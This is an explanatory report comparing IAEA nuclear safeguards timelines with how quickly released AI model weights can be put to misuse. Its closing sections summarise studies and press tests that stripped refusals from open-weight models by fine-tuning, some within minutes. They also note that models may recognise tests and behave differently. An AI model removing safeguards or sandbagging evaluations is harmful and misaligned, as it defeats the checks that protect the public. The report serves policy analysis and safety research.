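# Detection timelines for AI misuse and how quickly released models can be weaponized

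## Where does the idea of a detection timeline come from?

A detection timeline links how often someone checks on a dangerous technology to how quickly someone could use it to cause harm. Anyone who has an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run and alter the model. For AI, the question is how quickly someone could put a model to dangerous use once its weights are published online or stolen, and whether anyone would notice in time to act.

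The idea of a detection timeline comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body set up in 1957, checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Plant operators keep accounts of the material they hold, governments report those accounts to the agency, and inspectors count and measure the material, seal containers and review camera footage. This system of accounting and inspection is called nuclear safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme.

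The standard safeguards agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and non-nuclear-weapon states dates from 1972 and aims for "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". It does not define "timely" or "significant" in numbers. Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that an advisory group of technical experts worked on those definitions for several years and sent the agency its figures in 1977. The group called the figures provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and several are still in use.

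### How the rule works

The rule starts with diversion. The IAEA's current glossary (2022) defines this, for a state under the standard agreement, as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or "for purposes unknown". Because of those last words, as the IAEA (1985) explained in a booklet on its methods, inspectors need only establish that the material has left its declared use. They do not have to work out what became of it or prove that somebody was building a bomb with it.

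A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of nuclear power stations. These amounts allow for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. A state might take a significant quantity all at once or collect it in small amounts over an accounting period. The inspection intervals discussed below are meant to catch a state that takes it all at once.

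Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, and it depends on how much work remains. The IAEA's 2022 table lists 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and 1 to 3 weeks for pure chemical compounds of the same materials. If they are still in irradiated fuel, meaning fuel that has been in a reactor, conversion takes 1 to 3 months. Low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months. The IAEA was already using 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal in 1985.

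The agency bases these figures on an imagined state that has prepared everything in advance. The state has all the plants it needs. It has tested the process, for instance by making dummy components from substitute material, and has built, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The agency also leaves out the time needed to move the material to the plant, put the bomb together, and complete any later steps. Both choices shorten the estimate, so a conversion time is a cautious planning figure and a poor guide to how long any particular country would need.

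The agency also does not mean this as an accusation. The 1985 booklet compares the approach to airport security, which works only if staff treat every bag as one that might hold something forbidden, whoever is carrying it. Still, the figure depends as much on an assumption about the adversary as on the chemistry of the material. Without the hidden plants or the rehearsals, the same 8 kg of plutonium would take longer to convert. The agency later used this point to justify inspecting some countries less often.

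The last term, detection time, links the estimate to the inspectors' schedule. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary (IAEA, 2002) defined it as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, and said it should correspond approximately to conversion time. Under the looser 1985 wording, the two only had to be of the same order of magnitude. The 2022 edition instead defines detection time as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step on the path to a bomb, for example the time from the diversion until the end of the path. Under any of these definitions, if inspections are much further apart than the time needed to make a weapon, they may reveal a diversion only after it is too late to stop it.

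### The inspection intervals

The IAEA used detection times to decide how often to carry out checks. Its 2001 glossary listed three intervals, called timeliness detection goals: one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for material such as low-enriched uranium that a state would have to process much further. These goals applied to any state that the agency had not concluded was free of undeclared nuclear material and activities. For other states, the agency could allow longer intervals.

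| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Inspection interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

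Under the first row, inspectors can discover a diversion too late. Suppose they verify a store of plutonium metal on 1 June and the state removes 8 kg on 2 June. On the agency's own assumptions, the state finishes the metal parts between 9 and 12 June. The inspectors return on 1 July and find the shortfall about three weeks after the parts are finished.

The inspection schedule works slightly better for materials that take longer to convert. If the state takes irradiated fuel on 2 June and the next check is on 1 September, the parts could be ready on any date from 2 July to 2 September. The inspectors arrive a day early if the state needs the full three months and two months late if it needs only one. The calculation is similar for low-enriched uranium, which is checked yearly. The interval between checks matches the longest conversion time for these two materials, but exceeds it for the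 material closest to a bomb.

Seals and cameras are not enough by themselves, because somebody has to check them. In 1985 the agency used its timeliness goals to decide how often to review the film, examine the seals and verify the stock.

### The case against the intervals, and the agency's reasons

Cochran, writing from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, accepted the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal. He checked it against history: by his reconstruction Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. What he found "puzzling" was an interval of a month set beside it. He wanted the agency to set its detection goals at the lower end of each range of conversion times. (He also thought the significant quantities too large, which, if right, could change the conversion times too.)

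His more fundamental complaint was that both the month and the 7 to 10 days are "far too short to allow time for diplomatic pressure" to stop the bomb. This is consistent with his objection that a month is too long, which was about catching the conversion while it is under way. Even if an inspector noticed the loss on the first day, only about a week would remain, too little time for the agency's staff to finish a report to its governing board or for the board to pass the matter to the UN Security Council. Response time, the time needed to act on a detection, also has to fit inside the conversion time, and for metal it does not, however often inspectors visit.

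Cochran therefore argued that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold a significant quantity of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or to have enrichment or reprocessing plants of significant size. He saw no other remedy where inspections could not give enough warning.

In 1985, twenty years before Cochran wrote, the IAEA conceded that nobody can deduce the numbers from physics alone and that they rest on "technico-political judgement" and consensus among those concerned. The agency treats the detection goals as guidelines and adapts them to each plant according to what its agreement with the state allows, how well instruments can measure the material, and how many inspectors and how much equipment it has. It sets its targets "with their attainability in mind". It asks critics not to count a weaker target as a failure, since an inspection designed to find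 a larger loss still has some chance of finding a smaller one.

There are also practical reasons not to check too often. The standard agreement forbids undue interference in a state's peaceful nuclear work, and the time a full count takes limits how often it can be done. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) estimates that a full count of a large plant takes about a week, including the time to clean out equipment, measure the material and resolve discrepancies. One earlier analysis had recommended weekly counts to catch the loss of a single significant quantity, but these would leave such a plant little time for anything else.

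The agency's remaining argument is deterrence. A state that might be caught may decide not to try, even if inspectors are not certain to arrive first. The IAEA admits that this effect can't really be quantified, but it is a fair reason to think imperfect inspections are worth having. None of these arguments shows that a month is soon enough for plutonium metal, and the agency does not quite say that it is. They show what the agency has the resources to do and what its members will accept. Cochran adds that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept actual inspections even less frequent than the published goals.

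### What happened when something went missing

An inspection interval sets when inspectors look, but it doesn't ensure that they will detect anything or that anyone will act. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, collected cases in which a plant's nuclear material accounts didn't balance and the discrepancy took years to explain.

One was a fuel factory at Tokai-mura in Japan. Plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the gap between the accounts and the measured stock had grown to about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities. The agency wanted the operator to open the sealed work chambers and measure what was inside. The operator refused, and the dispute went on until an American pressure group publicized the discrepancy that year. In November 1996, after spending $100 million to clean out and replace equipment,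 the operator announced that it had brought the gap below 10 kg. Nothing in the case suggests a diversion, but for years inspectors could not rule one out from their measurements alone, at a plant where the goal was to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month.

The other telling case was an accident at the Thorp reprocessing plant in England, where a pipe leaked for months into a chamber below. By the time the operator announced the leak in May 2005, the spilled liquid held an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, was responsible for the plant and worked to the same one-month criterion as the IAEA. According to Lyman, the loss drew no attention for eight months. The first sign did come from the plant's nuclear accountants, which counts in favour of the method. But the method was supposed to detect a theft about one twentieth as large within one month.

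Measurement error is part of the trouble. Kuperman and colleagues cite a calculation for a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and measures its input to within one percent. If such a plant takes stock once a year, the smallest loss that accounting alone could be expected to reveal is 246 kg of plutonium, over thirty significant quantities. A more sensitive alarm would produce more false alarms, each of which interrupts the plant and makes the inspectors somewhat less credible. In 1985, the agency planned for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection and a false alarm rate below 5 percent.

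Lyman also argued that timely warning depends on the adversary being a government, which diplomats can threaten or persuade. Terrorists are immune to such pressure and may stay hidden for a long time once they have the material. It may be too late to stop them after a successful theft, he argued, so protection has to prevent the theft itself. The agency has no formal authority over such groups; it monitors states, which are responsible for dealing with thieves.

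### From fixed intervals to a plan for each state

All of these intervals apply only to material that a state has declared, so inspectors can meet them and still miss undeclared work. In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while under inspection, and that the agency had failed to detect it. Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that in the four best-known recent cases of illicit nuclear work, the agency appeared to meet its timeliness goals while the work went on, and detected the violations only in North Korea.

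The agency responded in stages. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the history into three concepts. The first, built around individual facilities, dates from the system's original design. The second, from around 2000, integrated old and new inspection powers. The third, introduced in 2004, was built around the state as a whole. Under the facility-based concept, a rulebook called the Safeguards Criteria set how often and how intensively plants were checked, based on the type of plant and the type and quantity of material, so reactors of the same type were treated much the same in any country.

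The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) explains why and how this changed. Besides the failure in Iraq, the agency had more plants and material to cover on a tight budget. Since 1997 it had also been offering states an additional protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The extra information and access allowed the agency to draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all the nuclear material in a state, declared or not, remains in peaceful use.

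Planning now begins with analysts working out every technically plausible way a given state could get material for a bomb, without judging whether it wants one. A country with a single reactor, for example, could remove spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret plant. For that route, the agency sets itself the task of detecting signs of secret reprocessing and chooses how to do it, perhaps by taking environmental samples from research institutes or visiting a site the state has not listed as nuclear. It also weighs six factors particular to the state, including the quality of the state's own accounting and how well it cooperates. The agency insists that these factors do not include political considerations.

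How this changes the intervals depends on whether a state has the broader conclusion. In 2013 the Criteria still governed most checks at declared sites in states without it. In states with it, the agency no longer tried to cover every route every year, and inspectors generally spent less time in the field. The agency was running such individual plans for 53 states that August. The reason for the difference is that the conversion time estimate assumes the diverter already has a secret plant ready. If the agency is satisfied that no such plant exists, the diverter would have to build one first, which takes time and may expose the scheme, so inspectors can come less often.

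Kuperman and colleagues accept the logic of relaxing the checks at declared plants but question two assumptions on which its safety depends: that the agency can be highly confident of finding every secret plant in a country, and that nobody can move the material to a second country for processing. On the first assumption, according to Lyman, the agency's own head of nuclear safeguards conceded that the additional protocol does not give inspectors enough authority to be sure of discovering all undeclared activity. It has also become harder for outsiders to judge how the system performs. The Washington think tank FDD (2017) complained that the agency still requires minimum timeliness goals at plants under the integrated approach but no longer reports in its annual review whether it has met them.

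The disagreement is about how much the agency can relax its checks when it has found nothing. Relaxing them considerably seems reasonable for a country that has given access to its records and facilities for decades. The new approach is still more demanding than a fixed calendar in one respect, because the agency has to know the country well enough to say what its fastest route would be.

### Breakout time and the Iran deal

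Diplomats use a related measure called breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. Breakout time ends when the uranium has been further enriched, whereas the conversion time for low-enriched uranium also includes making the finished metal parts. Breakout time also allows for a country that acts openly, by expelling inspectors and taking over a plant they had been watching. Other countries would then know at once, and would have the full breakout time to respond.

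The 2015 agreement between Iran, the United States and five other powers used breakout time as its measure. The Obama administration estimated that Iran's breakout time before the deal was two to three months, and wanted to lengthen it to at least a year for ten years or more. To that end, Iran agreed to reduce its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium.

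This reverses the IAEA's procedure. The agency takes the conversion time as given and tries to inspect often enough, whereas the negotiators first decided that they wanted a year's warning and then limited the equipment and the stock to provide it. This partly answered Cochran's complaint about diplomacy, because a year leaves time for reports, votes and sanctions. But the year's warning lasted only while Iran kept to the limits. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and in February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could produce one bomb's worth of material in about twelve days.

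### The AI terms

Applying the nuclear rule to AI requires an equivalent of nuclear material, and the obvious candidate is a model's weights. These are the very long list of numbers that mainly makes up a model like those behind today's chatbots. During training, a developer's computers adjust the numbers repeatedly until the model is good at continuing text, answering questions or writing software. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, but the resulting files fit on ordinary storage drives. Anyone with those files, some standard software and enough computing power can run the model.

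Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers or a partner's, so outsiders can only send requests and receive answers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because its developer may keep the training data and methods private and may attach a licence that forbids certain uses.

Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples, that alters how an existing model behaves or what it can do. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to summarise patient records in its own format. Fine-tuning needs far less computing than the original training, which is a large part of why open-weight models appeal to universities and small companies. Some developers also offer fine-tuning of closed models, but it runs through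 their own service, where staff can inspect the work and refuse it.

Model safeguards are measures a developer builds into or around a model to stop harmful use. Unlike nuclear safeguards, which are meant to detect misuse, they are mostly meant to prevent it. Some are in the weights, chiefly trained refusals, where the developer trains the model to turn down requests for help with, say, a weapon. Others are outside the weights, such as filters that screen requests and answers, and the developer's power to close the account of a customer who misuses the service. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves, the trained refusals come with the weights, but the filters work only if that person installs them, and the developer has no account to close.

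Published weights also cannot be recalled. When a developer finds a flaw in a closed model, it can change the version on its servers, and every user gets the new one. If it withdraws an open-weight model, it can remove the files from its own page and perhaps persuade a few hosting sites to do the same, but people keep the copies they have already saved. Those copies work as well as the original, run without an internet connection and do not report back to the developer, who will usually not know who has them. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the model can keep using the old one. A licence can make some uses a breach of contract, but this matters mostly to companies that can be identified and sued, and hardly at all to anyone else.

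Plutonium is easier to keep track of than a model's weights, because copying weights leaves the original in place. If a state removes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the store is 8 kg short, and the system of accounts, seals and monthly visits exists to find that shortfall.

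## What would count as conversion for an AI model?

Writers who compare nuclear inspection with AI usually treat computer chips, rather than model weights, as the equivalent of plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how inspectors check nuclear agreements and considers whether similar methods could enforce rules on training large AI models. Such training takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Baker sketches a scheme in which every chip carries an identifying number and states declare where the chips are. Inspectors then visit data centres, choose numbers at random and ask to see the matching chips.

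Baker is cautiously optimistic about this. As far as he could establish, no state has ever tried to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared plant under the standard IAEA agreement. States that cheated mostly built secret plants instead. He thinks the main obstacles to inspecting AI chips would resemble ones nuclear negotiators have already overcome, provided that engineers first find affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets and governments start with a limited system they can later expand.

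Von Knebel, in *Case Study*, also treats computing power as the closest thing AI has to nuclear material, but leaves open how much would make a significant quantity. Brundage (2025), in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks chips would be much easier to monitor than nuclear supplies, because the industry depends on one leading chipmaker, TSMC, and one maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, ASML.

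Counting chips helps if the worry is that somebody will build a dangerous model. It helps much less once the model exists, because running or fine-tuning it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Daley (2026) makes a related point about timing in *Proving the Negative*, a study of how the United States and China might verify limits on AI training. He writes that monitors who discover a forbidden training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model have "information, not a warning". When a model's weights are already in other hands, the comparison has to start from the weights instead of the chips.

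| Nuclear term | If the worry is building a dangerous model | If the worry is misusing an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Specialised chips | Weights |
| Significant quantity | Enough computing power to train a dangerous model | A level of dangerous ability |
| Diversion | Moving chips to a secret site, or using them for forbidden training | Publication or theft of the weights |
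| Conversion | Training the model | Removing model safeguards, adding missing ability, putting the model to use |

### Diversion: publication and theft

Stealing model weights resembles diverting nuclear material in that both take something away from the people who are supposed to control it. But a nuclear thief has to hide a shortfall. The IAEA's glossary lists ways to do this, such as falsifying the accounts, substituting dummy fuel, or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so there is no shortfall to hide, and the developer can detect the theft only by noticing the copying or finding the copy somewhere else.

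Publishing a model's weights is a worse match for nuclear diversion. The developer announces the release, so nobody has to detect it, and in most cases it breaks no rule. The harder task is detecting what people do with the weights afterwards. Nuclear inspectors don't need to know what missing material is for, but a published model has no declared use to compare against, and the developer rarely knows why someone has downloaded it. If an unknown purpose were enough, nearly every download would count as a diversion.

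A narrower test would have to pick out the harmful uses, and Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb* why that is difficult. A country has to enrich uranium to bomb grade or separate plutonium to build a nuclear bomb, but it can run nuclear power stations without doing either, so either activity is a reason to look closer. No comparable step separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, because someone misusing a model may do nothing unusual except ask it different questions. The same system that helps chemists find new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Klyman and Piliero go too far when they write that the two nuclear processes have no peaceful purpose, since some countries separate plutonium to make reactor fuel. The contrast with AI still holds, because an ordinary power station needs neither process.

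### Significant quantity: a threshold of ability

For weights, the counterpart of a significant quantity is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could give real help towards some specified harm, such as helping someone without specialist training to make a biological weapon. The number of copies hardly matters, because anyone with one copy can make more. Abilities also don't add up the way kilograms do. Two thefts of 4 kg of plutonium make a significant quantity, but two models that each fall just short of a threshold don't necessarily make one that passes it.

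The greater difficulty is measurement. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI ability has no physical equivalent. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but it can't prove that the model is unable to, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Rost adds that judging a very capable model may require something close to the model's own level of skill, whereas counting centrifuges requires no comparable ability.

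The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. If developers applied the same standard strictly to AI, almost any capable model would count as dangerous, because no test can rule out the possibility of harm. In practice, a threshold has to be based on the capabilities testers have found in a model, plus some margin for what they missed.

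The safety policies of the leading AI companies also share no common threshold for a dangerous capability, according to a comparison by the evaluation group METR that Rost reports. A threshold may still be workable, since the IAEA's own numbers began as provisional guidelines and rest partly on political judgement. Daley gives another nuclear example. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and neither came from the seismologists. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed the inspections.

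A threshold chosen because it is easy to measure may miss important dangers. Von Knebel draws this lesson from Iraq, where the IAEA met all its inspection goals and still missed the weapons programme. An AI company could likewise pass every agreed test with a model that is dangerous in some way the tests don't cover.

Even a well-chosen threshold may not stay valid for long, because model weights, unlike 8 kg of plutonium in storage, can become more useful after publication. Daley notes that some models gain new abilities when they use more computing on each answer, with no further training. Better surrounding software can have a similar effect, such as by letting a model run programs and check its own results. A model that falls short of a threshold when it is published may cross it a year later, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

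### Conversion: three stages

The IAEA plans its work around acquisition paths, the steps a state could take to obtain a significant quantity of bomb material in metal form. In one of its examples, a state diverts spent fuel, secretly separates the plutonium at a plant the agency knows about, and turns it into metal at one the agency doesn't know about. The route from an AI model's weights to serious harm also has distinct stages, and it helps to time them separately.

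Converting an AI model for misuse can involve three stages. One is removing its safeguards, mainly trained refusals. Another is improving the model at a harmful task that it would do badly even if it didn't refuse. The last is using the model, from running it to carrying out whatever part of an attack it can help with. Conversion time here means the time needed for whichever of these stages a particular misuse requires.

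Some misuses skip a stage, because a developer may publish a model with hardly any refusals, or a general-purpose model may already be good enough at the task. Otherwise, completing one stage quickly does not necessarily make a model dangerous. If someone quickly removes a model's refusals, its answers to dangerous questions may still be wrong or no better than a textbook's. A model with expert knowledge is also not yet a danger to the public if nobody can get it to share that knowledge.

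It is harder to say where conversion ends. The IAEA measures conversion time up to the finished metal parts. For AI, the natural stopping point depends on the harm. In a cyberattack, a model may be able to do much of the work itself, so there may be little delay between having a capable model and using it in an attack. With a biological weapon, the model mostly supplies advice, and a person still has to obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory. The time until the model can give useful help will be shorter than the time until an attack, which will depend largely on things other than the model. AI conversion times can be compared only if each one specifies both the harm and the stopping point.

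The IAEA's assumption of a fully prepared adversary applies fairly well to AI. The equivalent is someone who has the chips and software ready and has practised on an earlier model. This is more plausible than the nuclear version because anyone can practise on last year's open-weight models at home or on rented computers, whereas a secret plutonium plant is expensive and inspectors may find it. The relevant conversion time for planning is therefore the time a prepared, skilled person would need. A beginner starting from nothing would take longer, and some would never succeed.

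### What starts the clock?

In the nuclear case, the clock starts when material goes missing. For AI, three events could start it, and they leave different amounts of warning.

A closed model may reach a dangerous level of capability while its weights are still secure and the developer still controls access. This matters here mainly as advance notice, since an open-weight model may later match it. The notice is useful only if the developer tests for the dangerous capability and tells someone who can prepare.

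When a developer publishes weights, everyone learns the date, and prepared people anywhere can begin converting the model at once, but nobody knows who, if anyone, has begun. Adding the conversion time to the publication date therefore gives the earliest date harm could follow, though someone may start years later. When weights are stolen, the developer may not know the date of the theft, so part of the conversion time can pass before anyone is looking.

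Let L be the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. Let C be the conversion time and U the time a theft goes unnoticed.

- After a closed model reaches the dangerous level, a government that hears at once has about L + C before harm could come from an open-weight model.
- After publication it has C.
- After a theft it has C − U, or nothing if U is as long as C.

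The response must be completed in the time that remains. These sums are simplified, because C may change during the lag as tools improve, but they show why a single figure for "how fast AI can be weaponized" would be misleading.

### Has anyone published AI conversion times?

No one appears to have published an AI equivalent of the IAEA's table. A full version would need a row for each kind of starting model and separate figures for each kind of harm.

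*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of the two fields' inspection methods. Krawec takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI counterpart to each, both for model development and for computing power. She judges each one by its technical difficulty, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could start. She takes no position on whether to create an international AI inspectorate, commonly called an "IAEA for AI".

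Krawec rates the feasibility of three example tools. She gives a high rating to a public database of open-source information, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which developers would add information such as known cases of misuse to the documents they already publish about new models. She gives a low rating to a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre, since it would need a central body with the power to demand it. These tools could help someone find out what developers have and what has gone wrong, but not how long a misuser would need. An inspector would use that number to decide how often to apply the tools.

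Brundage writes that nobody knows how long AI breakout would take. It "could be hours, minutes, or even seconds" for some specific but important change, while the most dangerous activities might take months or more. He is writing mainly about inspecting large data centres, so his range is not an estimate for someone who has downloaded a model. He also describes a "last mile" problem. In Iran, inspectors could follow large-scale enrichment more easily than they could tell whether the government had decided to build a bomb. With AI, an inspectorate might keep track of the ten largest data centres and still miss that a company had switched off an important safety feature.

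The notes to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* (2025), part of a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, also borrow the idea of breakout time. Here it means the time from when a group starts trying to build a superintelligence to when it succeeds. The drafters give no figure, but they note that destroying existing chips would lengthen it, because the group would first have to learn to make its own. They decided that the extra time did not clearly justify destroying the chips.

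*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that any pause in AI development leave at least two to three years between the most capable permitted AI and AI that could carry out biological attacks or improve itself without human help. This figure is a target, chosen in the same way as the Iran negotiators' one year. It proposes reaching this target by limiting chips and, if necessary, destroying the weights of existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-6. The figure includes a large margin for error because the author wants to be confident that institutions would have at least one real year to react, though the author admits that one year is somewhat arbitrary. The post also concedes that destroying closed models cannot set anyone back further than the best open-weight model already published.

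Its most useful observation is that researchers use today's AI models to build better ones, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich the next batch. If these models also speed up the work of adding harmful ability to a model, AI conversion times will shrink as models improve. The IAEA has kept the same conversion time for plutonium metal for decades, but a table for AI might need revising with every major release.

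### Does the comparison survive?

Nuclear material and AI models have serious physical differences. A bomb uses up its plutonium, but any number of attackers can use copies of the same model weights at once. Baker notes that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and that AI has no obvious counterpart. Klyman and Piliero write that people tend to notice when reactors, fuel or scientists cross borders, while very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly. They conclude that the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities.

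These are strong objections to copying the IAEA's methods of counting and sealing, but they apply less to its rule about timing. That rule requires only that a harm takes time to prepare, that the preparation leaves a visible sign, and that somebody could act on the sign in time. Daley defends the comparison on similar grounds when he calls it "methodological, not strategic". He doubts that the bargain behind some nuclear treaties, in which both sides accept that they are vulnerable, would carry over to a race for AI. He instead takes practical questions from arms control, including whether detection would come soon enough to be useful.

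The timing rule also implies that checking more often won't help if preparing a misuse leaves no visible sign or takes less time than any response would. This is why Cochran wanted to keep bomb quantities of plutonium out of most states. If an AI model could be prepared for misuse that quickly or without visible signs, the last useful check would come before the developer published its weights.

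## How quickly can a released model's safeguards be removed?

Someone who has a model's weights can usually remove its refusals within minutes or days, depending partly on the model's size. Published costs range from a few dollars to about $1,200. Some recent open-weight models refuse so few harmful requests that a misuser can skip this stage. These times and costs cover only the first of the three stages of conversion.

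### The findings of 2023 and 2025

In October 2023 Xiangyu Qi and six colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*. Hadley (2026) recounts in *Guardrails Under Test* that ten training examples and a few dollars of fine-tuning were enough to remove a commercial model's safety behaviour. That model was closed, so its developer could at least have inspected the fine-tuning or refused to run it.

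The same month, Simon Lermen and two colleagues reported a similar result for an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The work cost less than $200, according to Hadley, and left the model refusing about one percent of requests.

A company that fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose, such as answering questions about its own products, can weaken the model's refusals without meaning to (Qi et al.). An altered model is therefore a poor warning sign for an inspector, because it doesn't prove that anyone intended harm.

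By 2025 researchers had proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive this kind of tampering. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that people could easily undo the current methods "in a matter of minutes". Developers had built those methods specifically to resist removal, so ordinary refusals should be no harder to remove. However, the statement summarises existing research and doesn't report a timed experiment.

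The defences looked stronger in published papers partly because their inventors often tested them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that compared inventors' claims with outsiders' results. Papers on defences often reported that a model could withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but when other researchers attacked the models, the best defences lasted several hundred steps.

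### Ten minutes, ninety minutes and a few days

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the refusals from Llama 3.3, which Meta had released in late 2024, in less than ten minutes, the shortest published time for a named model. It used software that anyone can download and needed no specialist hardware. The newspaper tested altered models with Alice, an AI safety company. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) is a syndicated copy of the report.

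Success meant that the altered Llama answered questions the original had refused, including one about a lethal dose of poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The newspaper did not report how many questions the testers asked, what share of the answers were correct, or whether the altered models had become worse at other things. The test showed that reporters could remove the safeguards quickly, but not that the altered models could competently help a poisoner.

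The maker of the removal software told the newspaper that he had stripped the refusals from Gemma 4, a newer Google model, within 90 minutes of its release. This figure is a better guide than the ten minutes to how soon after publication an altered version may exist, because it includes the time he needed to notice the release and download the files. The ten minutes covers only the removal work, on a model that had been public for over a year. He has an interest in advertising his software, and nobody else appears to have timed him. He is also close to the prepared adversary that the IAEA assumes, since he had the software ready before Google published the model.

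Very large models seem to take longer. Hadley writes that removing safeguards gets harder as models get larger, but that people have done it to large open-weight models within days of release. He also cites a July 2026 experiment on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, as evidence that targeted removal works at that scale. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removal at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Vonk is a blogger discussing tests by Anthropic, so the figure is weaker evidence than a published experiment. If the figure is roughly right, removing the safeguards costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to train such a model.

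Removing a model's safeguards was already cheap in 2023. Since then, the skill required has fallen more than the cost. Getting rid of the refusals used to take time and deep expertise but became much more accessible within a few months, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, similarly told the Financial Times that the work once took a more informed and persistent person than it does now.

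The difference between ten minutes and three days hardly matters for planning inspections. Both are shorter than the 7 to 10 days the IAEA allows for converting plutonium metal, and someone can remove the safeguards on a private computer where no inspector would see it. A weekly check would miss it, and a daily check usually would too.

### All 21 models in one study

The most systematic evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, a team led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. They set out to test whether tampering works across many models under the same conditions. Earlier studies had used different attacks and measures, which made this hard to judge. The University of Waterloo announced the results on 25 August in *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

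Researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, including some that imitated an honest user weakening a model's safeguards by accident. For each combination of model and method, they ran a search of forty trials and kept the result that made the model most harmful without much loss of general ability.

In the study, an altered model could lose at most a tenth of its original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that had answered 50 percent of the questions correctly, for example, still had to answer at least 45 percent correctly. This requirement is the study's main advantage over the newspaper's test. The researchers scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, giving higher marks to answers that were specific and convincing as well as compliant. After the most effective tampering, all 21 models scored above 0.74, far above their original scores.

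Five of the 21 were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had hardened by various methods, several of them meant to resist tampering, and these failed too. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Saad Hossain, who led the study, concluded that defences don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a published model stays safe after someone modifies it.

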